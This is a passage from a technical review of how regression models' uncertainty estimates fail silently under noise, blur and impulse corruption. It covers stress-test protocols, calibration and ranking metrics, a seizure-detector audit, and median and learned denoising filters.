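where $e_i$ is the original error, and this holds for just 13% of the photographs. An alarm set on clean data would stay quiet as well. A steady rank correlation within each corrupted test set is therefore compatible with completely silent failure. Mixing clean and corrupted inputs before computing the correlation gives a better test, because the result then also depends on whether the corrupted inputs get higher uncertainty than the clean ones.

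The deep ensemble in the engineering benchmark shows how far rank correlation and coverage can diverge on real data. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between its interval widths and its errors was 0.65, high enough to make a method look trustworthy, but its 95% intervals covered only 60% of the true values. The networks tended to disagree more where their errors were larger, but not by enough to maintain coverage. If the errors were Gaussian and the shortfall were the same everywhere, the intervals would have had to be about 2.3 times as wide to cover 95%. A developer could calculate that correction only after measuring errors on the new data, and the benchmark did not test whether a correction fitted on the old data would help.

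### Tests with noise and blur

Three studies added noise or blur to images and measured how reported uncertainty related to error. None tested impulse noise or JPEG compression, the two corruptions the manuscript-dating model handled worst.

The first study concerns particle image velocimetry, which measures how a fluid moves by photographing small particles in it twice in quick succession. A network estimates the displacement at each point from the two pictures. *On Uncertainty Prediction for Deep-Learning-based Particle Image Velocimetry* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to estimate the uncertainty of these displacements. One uses a second network that takes the pictures and the estimated motion and learns to predict the size of the error, much as a variance head does. Another uses the spread of estimates from four separately trained networks. The third runs one network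 on the pictures at four rotations, turns the results back and uses their spread.

They tested each at three levels of Gaussian noise and three levels of Gaussian blur, and also on computer-generated scenes unlike the training data. Each cell below gives the coverage, then the rank correlation.

| Condition | Second network | Four networks | Four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 90%, 0.73 | 67%, 0.49 | 77%, 0.47 |
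| Strongest noise | 83%, 0.28 | 70%, 0.37 | 79%, 0.43 |
| No blur | 100%, 0.88 | 100%, 0.82 | 100%, 0.38 |
| Strongest blur | 98%, 0.20 | 100%, −0.33 | 100%, 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar scene | 5%, 0.66 | 57%, 0.56 | 49%, 0.65 |

Noise and blur mostly left the scale of the uncertainty intact but damaged its ranking of the errors. Under the strongest blur, the four networks even disagreed less where the errors were larger. The unfamiliar scene had the opposite effect on the second network. It still ranked the errors about as well as on clean pictures, where it had the highest rank correlation of the three methods, but its intervals covered only 5% of the true values, by far the lowest coverage of the three. The spread-based methods lost less coverage, perhaps because their uncertainty comes from predictions on the new picture rather than from a learned link between appearance and error.

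The noise-free and blur-free conditions should use the same pictures, yet the four networks' coverage is 67% without noise and 100% without blur, so something else in the evaluation must have changed. The definition of coverage is also unclear. The published formula counts errors smaller than one standard deviation, which should include 68% of them if they are Gaussian, while the text describes two standard deviations and an expected coverage of 95%. If the formula is right, the four networks had almost ideal coverage on noise-free pictures and the second network was underconfident, but if the text is right, the four networks were badly overconfident.

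Wang and colleagues also don't report the error on the noisy pictures, so readers can't tell how much the noise increased it. If brightness ran from 0 to 255, the strongest noise had a standard deviation of only about three grey levels.

The second study offers the most direct comparison between types of method. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, tested their own method (HCM) against a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential regression on indoor depth estimation. HCM splits the target, a list of numbers treated as a vector, into a magnitude $R$ and a direction $d$ of length 1. The network predicts both, but nothing forces the predicted direction $\hat d$ to have length exactly 1. The uncertainty is the amount by which it deviates, scaled by the predicted magnitude:

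$$u(x) = \hat R\,\big|\,\|\hat d\|-1\,\big|.$$

Ambiguity tends to shorten the predicted direction vector. If two perpendicular unit vectors are equally likely, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which has a length of about 0.71.

Choi and colleagues also prove a link to the error:

$$\|\hat y - y\| \ge u(x)\,(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{|\hat R - R|}{\hat R\,\|\hat d - d\|}.$$

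As long as the magnitude is much more accurate than the direction, $\varepsilon$ is small and a high $u$ implies a large error. But a predicted direction of length 1 that points the wrong way gives $u = 0$ however large the error is, which would be a silent failure. The method also seems less suited to single numbers such as dates. It handles them by writing the target twice, as $(y, y)$, but then all positive targets share one direction, so averaging over several possible dates would not shorten the predicted direction unless the developer first shifted the labels so that some were negative.

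Before the test, they rescaled each method's uncertainty on a validation set to bring its coverage as close as possible to that of a Gaussian, for which 95% of values fall within two standard deviations and 99.7% within three. They then added Gaussian noise to each photograph, with a standard deviation chosen at random between 0 and 0.5.

| Method | Coverage at two standard deviations | Coverage at three | Rank correlation with error | Average error (RMSE) |
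|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential regression | 92.5% | 98.8% | 0.14 | 0.124 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.3% | 96.5% | 0.26 | 0.119 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.8% | 97.6% | 0.47 | 0.123 |
| HCM | 88.0% | 91.7% | 0.54 | 0.149 |

HCM ranked the errors best but had the worst coverage. About 8% of its errors were larger than three standard deviations, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian distribution. The average gap between its predicted and actual errors was 0.216, larger than the average error, which is possible only if it greatly overestimated some uncertainties while underestimating others. Its predictions were also about 20% less accurate than the ensemble's.

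Evidential regression, the type of method in the manuscript-dating model, showed nearly the opposite pattern, with the best coverage of the four methods at three standard deviations but the worst ranking. The deep ensemble was nearly the best on both measures, so it would be a sensible default if this were the only evidence.

The favourable coverage figures show that ordinary methods don't always fail badly under noise. But they are averages over all noise strengths, and the published comparison doesn't break them down by strength. Good coverage on lightly damaged photographs could therefore hide very low coverage on the most damaged ones.

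Choi and colleagues also tested the four methods on measurements from a semiconductor factory, without adding noise. HCM's rank correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.12 for the ensemble and slightly negative values for dropout and evidential regression. Evidential regression, at −0.18, tended to report less uncertainty where it was more wrong. The ensemble again did better than dropout and evidential regression, but its correlation was too weak to be of much use.

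In the third study, uncertainty did rise steadily as the corruption increased. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) proposes IO-CUE, a separate network that estimates an existing regressor's uncertainty without changing the regressor. IO-CUE takes the input and the regressor's prediction and learns a variance with the Gaussian loss used for a variance head, but with the mean fixed. On clean indoor photographs, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and the depth errors was 0.53, compared with 0.40 for a deep ensemble.

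Bramlage and Curio then added Gaussian noise at seven levels, from a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.5, and the average uncertainty rose with the noise. To find out why, they paired each noisy photograph with the prediction for its clean version. The uncertainty rose almost as much, so IO-CUE was responding mainly to the noise in the photograph rather than to its effect on the prediction.

This is good evidence that learned uncertainty does not always stay flat under corruption. It is weaker evidence about whether the intervals were wide enough, because the results are only graphs of average uncertainty against noise and error, without coverage. In another experiment by the same researchers, IO-CUE was given predictions from regressors it had not been trained to assess, for images altered by blur, flipping, colour changes or conversion to grey. It identified which conditions were harder for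 each regressor but did not predict the size of the errors, which suggests that error size is harder to predict than relative difficulty.

Fitting IO-CUE on more data for the same number of training steps improved its calibration but lowered its rank correlation. Bramlage and Curio conclude that a version fitted on little data may detect that a prediction is wrong without giving a good estimate of how wrong it is.

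IO-CUE was also less sensitive than an ensemble to some unfamiliar images, although it had the better ranking on clean photographs. The chance that a random mirror image of an indoor photograph got a higher uncertainty than a random familiar image was 0.79 with IO-CUE and 0.97 with the ensemble.

### Building the response into the formula

All of these methods leave it to training, or to chance disagreement, whether uncertainty rises on a damaged input. An alternative is to make the variance depend directly on how unusual the input is. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, do this with a density model, which estimates how common a given set of features $z$ was among the training examples. With $p(z)$ for that density and $s(z)$ for a positive factor learned from the data, the reported variance is

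$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{2\,p(z)\,s(z)}.$$

If the density $p(z)$ falls to a hundredth of its usual value and $s(z)$ stays the same, the standard deviation grows tenfold, but the predicted mean doesn't change because its formula doesn't include $p(z)$. The regressor needs only one pass through the network, so it takes much less compute to run than an ensemble.

For certain density models, including a mixture of Gaussians, the density approaches zero as the features move infinitely far from the training data, so the reported variance grows without limit. This is a stronger guarantee than an ordinary variance head can provide. However, it doesn't cover how quickly the variance grows at the moderate distances that a noisy photograph might produce, and nothing ties that growth to the growth of the error. Bui and Liu report that their method is competitive with other modern regressors on weather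 forecasting and depth estimation under shift.

The formula also does not protect against feature collapse, because the density stays high when a corrupted input has nearly the same features as a familiar one.

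## How do you stress-test a regressor for silent failure?

A stress test applies several corruptions at increasing severity to inputs with known answers, and records both the regressor's error and its reported uncertainty at each severity. Most corruption benchmarks record only the error, so they can't distinguish a silent failure from one in which the uncertainty also rises.

### The ImageNet-C template

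The usual starting point is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built in 2019 for image classifiers. They ran finished networks, without retraining, on validation photographs under 15 corruptions at five severities. A network's score for corruption $c$ is its total error rate over the five severities $s$, divided by the same total for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the baseline:

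$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Dividing by a baseline puts hard corruptions such as fog on the same scale as mild ones such as brightness changes. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 scores.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions and asked researchers who did so to disclose it. They also saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with Gaussian noise has slight compression damage as well. This hardly matters for ranking classifiers, but anyone testing a regressor as sensitive to compression as the manuscript-dating model should save the corrupted images in a lossless format.

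A stress test for a regressor should use ImageNet-C's grid of corruption types and severities. ImageNet-C does not measure uncertainty, so the test should record both error and uncertainty for each combination. It should not reduce the results to a single average.

### The protocol

Several safeguards in the steps below come from *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026), an audit of programs that detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings.

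1. List the corruptions that could plausibly reach the regressor in use, with a physical cause for each, such as a dirty scanner glass or a failing cable. Include some that change every pixel or sample slightly and some that change a few completely.
2. Fix several severities for each corruption, from barely noticeable to severe, and add a clean condition.
3. Set aside inputs with known answers that played no part in training, tuning or calibration. Keep all inputs from one page, patient or machine together.
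4. Write down the limits that will count as failure, and the share of inputs on which the regressor may abstain.
5. Apply each corruption to the raw inputs, before the regressor's own preprocessing, and save the random seed. Use the same inputs in every condition.
6. Run the unchanged regressor. For every input, record the true value, the prediction, the interval, the reported uncertainty and whether an alarm sounded.
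7. For each corruption, plot the mean error and the mean reported uncertainty against severity on a logarithmic scale.

On a logarithmic scale, two curves that grow by the same factor stay the same distance apart. If the error curve rises faster than the uncertainty curve, the error is growing by a larger factor than the uncertainty. You can then tell from the coverage and alarm records for that condition whether the failure is silent.

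A stress test can apply the same random noise pattern to every input or draw a new one for each. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a test of networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans, applied the same noise pattern to every scan within a condition, so that the scans differed only in anatomy. With impulse noise, a shared pattern would corrupt the same pixels in every image, as stuck sensor pixels do, while a new pattern for each image is closer to transmission errors.

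Test inputs are also not fully independent of one another. The manuscript study's 23,514 test patches overlap and come from only about 20 pages. Mohammadi and Zarei account for such dependence by resampling whole patients with replacement 2,000 times. For each resample, they recompute each condition's change from the clean result, and they report the middle 95% of these changes. Because each change compares results on the same patients, a patient who is difficult in every condition has little effect on it.

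The test no longer takes much programming. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library, includes corruptions modelled on ImageNet-C and a tutorial that previews five severities side by side. But passing the test shows only that the regressor withstands artificial versions of the listed corruptions. The brain-tumour study therefore treats its corruptions as a proxy for changes in scanning, not a substitute for testing on scans from new sources.

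### How strong should the noise be?

A badly chosen noise amplitude can cause a failure that has little to do with the model. Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026), in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, tested two systems that detect heart murmurs in sound recordings from 942 patients. Their first version of salt-and-pepper noise set the corrupted audio samples to the limits of the recording's full range, and accuracy collapsed with only 1% of the samples corrupted. They attributed the collapse to the size of the spikes rather than to fragile models, and reduced the spikes to three times the signal's local standard deviation.

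Suppose a quiet stretch of a recording has a standard deviation of one twentieth of full scale, so that full-scale spikes are 20 standard deviations high. If noise replaces a fraction $p$ of the samples with spikes of $k$ standard deviations, then, relative to the signal's own power, the power of the change is

$$p\,(k^2 + 1).$$

At $p = 0.01$, this is about 4 for the full-scale spikes and 0.1 for the smaller ones. Two tests labelled "1% salt-and-pepper noise" can therefore differ fortyfold in power. The problem is milder in photographs, where black and white are usually only a few standard deviations from the average brightness.

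Whether the original collapse was artificial depends on the equipment. If a loose connector sends full-scale spikes, the first version of the test was the realistic one. Ladislaus and colleagues changed the amplitude after seeing the result, which is hard to avoid in a first study but risks adjusting the test to fit expectations. It would be safer to take the amplitude from recordings of actual faults, or to vary the amplitude and the share of corrupted samples separately and publish the results for every combination. Very large spikes could also hide a silent failure, because they may raise the reported uncertainty where moderate ones would not. Even with the smaller spikes, one system's accuracy fell to 0.23 when 10% of the samples were corrupted.

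Preprocessing also changes the effective severity. In the same study, it raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 5 to 12 decibels in one system and lowered it by 4 to 9 in the other. An input with a nominal ratio of 10 decibels would so reach the first network at 15 to 22 decibels and the second at 1 to 6. This is a fair comparison of the complete systems, but it can't show which network is more robust.

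The brain-tumour study set its maximum severity by inspecting previews of the damaged scans. This limit makes sense when testing accuracy, since nobody expects a good answer from an unreadable image. A test for silent failure should include more severe damage, because a regressor can still respond well to an unreadable image by giving a very wide interval.

### What each measure can miss

Suppose a regressor estimates the ages of five people, first from clean photographs and then from noisy copies. All figures are in years.

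| Photograph (invented figures) | Clean error | Clean reported standard deviation | Noisy error | Noisy reported standard deviation | Half-width of noisy 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 12 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 24 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 30 | 6.6 | 10.9 |

The noise makes every error six times larger but every reported standard deviation only 10% larger. Photographs with higher reported uncertainty still always have larger errors, so the rank correlation is perfect, but none of the intervals reported for the noisy photographs contains the true age.

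| Measure | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 3 | 18 |
| Mean reported standard deviation | 4 | 4.4 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 100% | 0% |
| Mean interval width | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| Root mean square of standardised residuals | 0.72 | 3.9 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Area under the sparsification error curve | 0 | 0 |

The simplest comparison uses growth ratios, which divide the mean error and mean uncertainty in a condition by their clean values. Here the ratios are 6 for error and 1.1 for uncertainty. They do not account for how wide the clean intervals were. The error ratio can also stay low if the regressor was already inaccurate on clean inputs, because errors on a bounded target have little room to grow. And a few very large uncertainties can raise the mean while most stay flat, which the median would show.

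Coverage detects the failure in the example, but a miss by one year lowers it as much as a miss by a century. It also has to be read together with interval width, which alone doesn't show whether the intervals contain the true values. If a method sometimes gives an unbounded interval, the developer has to count those cases as abstentions, because a single one makes the average width infinite.

A standardised residual expresses each error in units of its own reported uncertainty:

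$$z_i = \frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

If the uncertainty has the right scale, the root mean square of these values is 1. In the example, it rises from 0.72 to 3.9, which shows both that the uncertainty is too small and by how much. However, a few extreme cases can dominate it. *n-MeRCI* (Moukari, Simon and colleagues, 2019) uses a more robust version, the 95th percentile of the ratio $|y_i-\hat{y}_i|/\sigma_i$ over all inputs. Multiplying the reported uncertainties by this factor, $\lambda$, would make them cover 95% of the errors. In the example, $\lambda$ grows 5.5-fold. The final n-MeRCI score applies this scaling before comparing methods, so it is the same for the clean and noisy photographs. This makes $\lambda$ more useful than the score for a stress test.

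A stress test also needs to track the sign of the residuals, because corruption can shift every estimate in the same direction. Noise that adds 40 years to every estimate produces a large mean error but no extra scatter. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) subtract the mean error before comparing the remaining scatter with the reported uncertainty, so their ratio would not detect such a shift. They report the mean error separately, which is necessary whenever this ratio is used.

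### Measures of ranking

Pooling the clean and noisy photographs lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.64. This makes the test better at exposing the failure, but 0.64 would still look respectable in most published comparisons.

The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) is the other common measure of ranking. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) introduced it for networks that estimate motion between video frames. The calculation discards the predictions with the highest reported uncertainty, a few at a time, and tracks the mean error of those that remain. It then repeats the process with an ideal ordering, called the oracle, that always discards the largest errors. AUSE is the area between the two curves. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, write it as

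$$\text{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{\text{MAE}(U_a) - \text{MAE}(O_a)}{\text{MAE}(S)}\,da,$$

where $S$ is the full test set, $U_a$ is what remains after discarding the most uncertain fraction $a$, and $O_a$ is what remains after discarding the fraction $a$ with the largest errors. A value of 0 means a perfect ordering.

*Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (2026) defines AUSE without dividing by the overall error. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026), which concerns three-dimensional reconstruction, points out that this undivided version mixes the size of the errors with the quality of the ranking, and uses a normalised version to compare conditions. If a corruption makes every error ten times larger without changing the ranking, the undivided AUSE also grows tenfold, but the normalised one stays the same. The undivided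 AUSE might therefore seem to detect a silent failure, but it would grow just as much if the uncertainty had also grown tenfold.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise replacing Spearman correlation with AUSE, but part of their evidence seems to come from a calculation error. On one artificial dataset, their ensemble had an almost perfect AUSE of 0.007 but a Spearman correlation of −0.04. The errors on that dataset ranged widely, so ranking them that well by uncertainty should give a correlation near 1.

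Their test with noisy images is more useful. A network estimated how far each point shifts between the two pictures of a stereo camera, which indicates the point's distance. As Gaussian noise increased, the average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, while AUSE improved from 0.159 to 0.099. The calibration error, which adds up the squared gaps between stated and observed rates, also improved, from 0.266 to 0.169. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues conclude that the network can quantify its uncertainty under noise. They may be right, but if the uncertainties were far too large on clean images, growing errors would improve the calibration even if the uncertainties stayed the same. The mean uncertainty would show whether this happened, but the published results don't include it.

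Gallant and Wilson found that the uncertainty in their river flow forecasts ranked errors well but understated their size. They trained an ensemble of ten networks on 269 river basins in western Canada and used its spread as the uncertainty. Over the whole test period, AUSE was 0.071, close to the oracle. But the scatter of the errors was about twice the spread at ordinary flows, and 18 times the spread on days when a river exceeded its highest flow in the training period. Some of this gap is expected because the spread leaves out measurement error and river gauges are less reliable in floods. Sorting by predicted flow alone gave almost the same AUSE, so the good ranking may largely reflect large errors at high flows.

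They also fitted a line to log error against log spread, leaving out the highest tenth of flows. The slope was 1.30, so a tenfold increase in spread went with a twentyfold increase in error. If the slope had been 1, a single constant factor could have corrected the scale everywhere. Fitting the same line across the severities of a corruption would show whether a regressor's uncertainty is too low by a constant factor or falls further below the error as severity increases.

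### Averages that hide a silent failure

If coverage is 90% under 14 corruptions and 20% under the fifteenth, the average is 85%, which a reader would take for slight overconfidence. The mean corruption error can hide a failure in the same way, and it also averages over severities. In the manuscript study's main table, uncertainty rises in every damaged condition only because the table leaves out impulse noise.

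*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) applied eight corruptions to brain scans and found that uncertainty generally rose as the tumour outlines got worse. The exception was occlusion, which hides part of the image. Under occlusion, the chance that a failed case had higher uncertainty than a successful one was only 0.293, so using high uncertainty to find failures would work worse than guessing, which would give 0.5. A stress-test report should include the results for every condition and identify the worst one.

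Combining predictions can hide a failure too. One of the heart-murmur systems classifies short stretches of sound and reports a murmur if any of the patient's recordings has enough stretches classified as murmur. Under salt-and-pepper noise, this rule scored higher than a simple majority vote in 59 of 60 comparisons. Its lead grew from 2.9 percentage points on clean recordings to 16.8 with 5% of the samples corrupted. Ladislaus and colleagues conclude that the noise increased disagreement between stretches, which the system's rule hid.

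In manuscript dating, Chodavarapu also combines patch dates into page dates and uses the spread between patches as the page's uncertainty. On 18 clean pages, the rank correlation between this uncertainty and the error was 0.905. But if noise shifted the predicted dates of all patches on a page towards the same wrong date, the spread would stay small. The test should therefore cover both the individual predictions and the combined result that users see.

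### Limits set in advance

If the limit for failure isn't written down before the test, almost any regressor can pass. Error nearly always grows faster than uncertainty somewhere on the grid, and a developer who has seen the results can choose a definition of failure that just excludes those cases. Mohammadi and Zarei counted a condition as a material degradation only if their accuracy score fell by at least 0.02 and the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely below zero. For a regressor with 90% intervals, a comparable rule might require coverage of at least 80% in every condition unless the alarm sounds on most of the inputs.

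The limit also has to allow for chance. If true coverage is 90%, coverage measured on 200 independent test inputs has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Across 75 independent conditions, the lowest result would typically be around 85% even if nothing were wrong. When conditions share the same inputs, their results vary together, so the lowest would usually be less extreme, but a limit of 89% would still cause many false alarms.

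Abstention needs a limit because a regressor that always abstains never fails silently. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, plots the error rate against the share of cases retained. This curve is good for comparing methods, but it is too easy to choose a point on it after the test. In the invented example, a threshold of 2.1 years would reject all five noisy photographs, but also four of the five clean ones.

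A fairer procedure sets the abstention threshold on separate clean data, for example so that the regressor abstains on 5% of them, and then keeps it fixed. The agreed abstention rate applies to clean and mildly damaged inputs. Under severe corruption, more abstention is a good sign, and the important figure is the coverage among the predictions the regressor still releases.

### An audit of seizure detectors

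RobustSeiz is one example of a complete audit. It tests seizure detectors, which mark stretches of an electroencephalogram (EEG) as seizure or no seizure. They are not regressors, but they can also fail loudly or silently. Mohammadi and Zarei tested four detectors on three public datasets under 36 altered conditions and compared each result with the clean one. They excluded a detector-dataset pair if the dataset had contributed to the detector's training or could not be converted to the electrode format the detector needs. This left eight pairs and 288 results, 89 of which were material degradations.

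Researchers plotted the change in seizure detectors' sensitivity, the share of seizures detected, against the change in their false alarm rate. If both fall, the detector is failing silently, and hospital staff would notice only fewer alarms. The researchers call a surge in false alarms "alarm flooding", which is a nuisance but easy to notice. The table gives results for SeizureTransformer, the largest of the four detectors, on recordings from 43 patients.

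| Condition | Sensitivity | False alarms per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.57 | 16.7 |
| Impedance noise, 50 µV peak | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| Impedance noise, 100 µV peak | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| Impedance noise, 200 µV peak | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial change of 5% that provokes detections | 0.96 | 242.8 |

Impedance noise is a slow drift in the signal caused by poor or drying electrode contact. At its strongest, it cut sensitivity to about a tenth of its clean value and left false alarms at 4%.

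The main cause was a normalisation step. SeizureTransformer divides each channel by its standard deviation over the whole recording and only afterwards filters out slow waves. If the EEG has standard deviation $\sigma_s$ and the independent noise $\sigma_n$, the division shrinks the EEG by the factor

$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_n^2/\sigma_s^2}}$$

compared with a clean recording. The later filter removes most of the noise, but the EEG stays small. At 200 µV, the median factor in twelve recordings was 0.27, so seizures reached the network at about a quarter of their usual size and rarely crossed its detection threshold.

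Mohammadi and Zarei suggest filtering before normalising. That may help SeizureTransformer, but another detector, EEGNet, already does this and fared no better, with sensitivity falling from 0.58 to 0.03. Its filter passes everything above 0.5 Hz, and the noise extends to about 1 Hz, so enough noise remains to inflate the divisor. Normalisation also isn't the whole explanation, because EventNet doesn't normalise and its sensitivity still fell from 0.64 to 0.24.

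A regressor that divides each input by its own standard deviation has the same weakness, which both spikes and slow noise can trigger. If 1% of the samples become spikes 20 standard deviations high, the rest of the signal shrinks to about 45% of its usual size. A network that predicts a machine's remaining life could then treat a strong fault signal as a weak one, and nothing obvious would make a variance head given the same shrunken signal report more uncertainty.

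The audit also included spikes four times the signal's typical size. With 1% of the samples affected, EEGNet failed silently on the 43 patients. Its sensitivity fell from 0.58 to 0.26, and its false alarms fell from 28 a day to 2.4. On a different dataset, the same spikes increased EventNet's false alarms 14-fold. The same corruption can therefore cause silent failure with one model and dataset and many more false alarms with another.

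For the two detectors with dropout layers, Mohammadi and Zarei also measured certainty as the agreement among five dropout passes. Certainty fell in only 13 of 53 material degradations, rose in 23, and did not change significantly in 17. Part of the rise is almost automatic, because most of a recording contains no seizure, and when a detector stops reporting seizures its passes agree nearly everywhere. But under the noise that stopped the detectors from reporting seizures, certainty also rose during actual seizures, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures come from only ten patients per dataset, and most of the overall changes were below 0.03.

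A developer can use the same plot for a regressor by putting the growth in error on one axis and the share of predictions that trigger an alarm on the other. Silent failures are the conditions where the error grows but the alarm rate stays flat or falls.

One model's test results don't reliably predict another's. EventNet was the most accurate detector on the clean recordings of the 43 patients, yet its accuracy score fell by 0.33 under impedance noise. Mohammadi and Zarei ranked the 36 conditions by how much they harmed each detector. The rankings from two datasets had a correlation of 0.86 for EEGNet and 0.74 for EventNet, but correlations between different detectors on the same dataset ranged from 0.15 to 0.71. A developer who replaces the network or changes the preprocessing should therefore run the whole test again.

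## Does filtering the input or training on noisy inputs prevent it?

Filtering the input and training on noisy inputs can both reduce a regressor's error under impulse noise. Whether they also keep its intervals wide enough is largely unknown, because the closest regression studies measured error but not coverage. Both methods work best on the kind of noise the developer planned for, so a regressor can still fail silently under a different kind.

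### How a median filter removes an impulse

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. Suppose a patch of parchment has brightness values near 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, and impulse noise turns one pixel black:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 200 & 198 & 202 \\ 201 & 0 & 199 \\ 203 & 197 & 200 \end{bmatrix}$$

The nine values in order are 0, 197, 198, 199, 200, 200, 201, 202 and 203. The fifth is 200, so the filter replaces the black pixel with 200. A corrupted value of 100 instead of 0 would give the same result, because the median depends on the order of the values, not how extreme the outlier is.

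A mean filter would replace the black pixel with $1600/9 \approx 178$, which is still visibly too dark. The black pixel is also in the window of each of its eight neighbours, so the filter would darken them by about 22 levels too.

The median fails when too many pixels in the window share the same extreme value. If five of the nine are black, the output is black. Salt-and-pepper noise is somewhat easier to remove than this suggests, because black and white pixels fall at opposite ends of the order. With four black and four white pixels, the one intact pixel is still in the middle. If noise replaces each pixel with probability $p$, half the time with black and half with white, the filter's output is still an impulse with probability

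$$2\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)^{9-k},$$

assuming that the original image has no pure black or white. This is about 1 in 15,000 at $p = 0.1$, 4% at $p = 0.4$ and 43% at $p = 0.75$. If a faulty sensor produces only black pixels, 27% of the output is still black at $p = 0.4$.

Median filtering also erases thin strokes, which matter to a network that dates pages by their script. A vertical pen stroke one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 window centred on it, so the median is the colour of the parchment and the stroke disappears. A stroke two pixels wide fills six and survives, but it loses a pixel at each end, where only four of the nine are dark. A 5 × 5 window tolerates more noise but erases strokes up to two pixels wide.

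### Filters that replace only suspect pixels

A switching filter uses a detector to find pixels that look like impulses and applies the median only to those pixels. *Фiльтрацiя iмпульсного шуму на цифрових зображеннях з використанням детектору iмпульсiв* (Товт and Брила, 2026), a Ukrainian study of impulse-noise filters, compared two such detectors on ten greyscale photographs.

One detector, an older rule called DRID, sorts the window's pixels by brightness. It flags the centre pixel if that pixel is among the few darkest or lightest and a large gap separates its brightness from the next pixel's brightness. In the parchment example, the black pixel ranks lowest and the gap is 197. The other detector is a very small neural network that takes the nine brightness values and outputs the probability that the centre pixel is an impulse. After training on 80,000 windows, it classified 98.8% of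 test windows correctly.

The table gives the root mean square error in grey levels for one of the photographs, labelled "Cambridge", calculated from the published quality scores.

| Pixels replaced by noise | No filter | 3 × 3 median | Median with neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| 2% | 20.1 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 31.3 | 14.8 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 44.1 | 15.6 | 7.2 |
| 40% | 88.3 | 35.1 | 30.5 |

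On the photograph with 1% noise, the plain median filter did slightly more damage than the noise, because it altered fine detail across the whole image when only one pixel in a hundred was corrupted. It improved the other nine photographs, but much less than the neural detector did.

The detector's advantage nearly disappears at 40% noise. Товт and Брила attribute this to the large number of impulses, which makes the detector fire so often that it behaves much like a plain median filter. The training data may also have contributed. They corrupted only the centre pixel of each training window, whereas at 40% noise about three of its eight neighbours are also corrupted. They also used only black and white impulses, so the training data contained no mid-grey ones.

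### Learned denoisers

Some learned denoisers, which are networks trained to turn a noisy image into a clean one, keep the median filter as a component. *A Convolutional Neural Networks Denoising Approach for Salt and Pepper Noise* (2018) describes a method that detects and smooths the impulses, or pixels replaced by noise, before the network refines the image, because those pixels carry no information useful to the network. *Convolutional Neural Network with Median Layers for Denoising Salt-and-Pepper Contaminations* (2019) puts median filters inside the network, which usually improved the quality score by about 0.5 decibels, equivalent to roughly 6% less error.

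Laine, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *High-Quality Self-Supervised Deep Image Denoising*, derived a softer version of the switching filter. Their network looks at a pixel's surroundings, without the pixel itself, and predicts its clean value as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and some standard deviation. If $y$ is the observed value, $f(y)$ the height of that Gaussian at $y$, and $p$ the probability that noise replaces a pixel with a random value, the best estimate for a greyscale pixel is

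$$\hat{x} = \frac{p\,\mu + (1-p)\,f(y)\,y}{p + (1-p)\,f(y)}.$$

Suppose $p = 0.1$ and the network predicts 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. An observed value of 0.82 is plausible, so it gets about 98% of the weight and the pixel hardly changes. An observed value of 0 is so implausible that it gets almost no weight, and the output is 0.80.

With half of all pixels replaced by random colours, this denoiser scored 31.6 decibels, close to the 32.0 of one trained on pairs of noisy and clean images. A version that did not use the observed pixel scored 29.5. The method relies on an explicit model of the noise, although it can estimate $p$ from noisy images.

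Learned denoisers lose detail too. Mandal, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Textures is a Different Ballgame Altogether!*, report that even deep networks often smooth away intricate patterns and repeated structures. A learned filter for room-temperature readings in *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) worked well even when the noise variance was 200% larger than in training, but beyond the training range it could no longer reproduce weak effects such as the slight cooling from ventilation.

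### Is it safe to filter before predicting?

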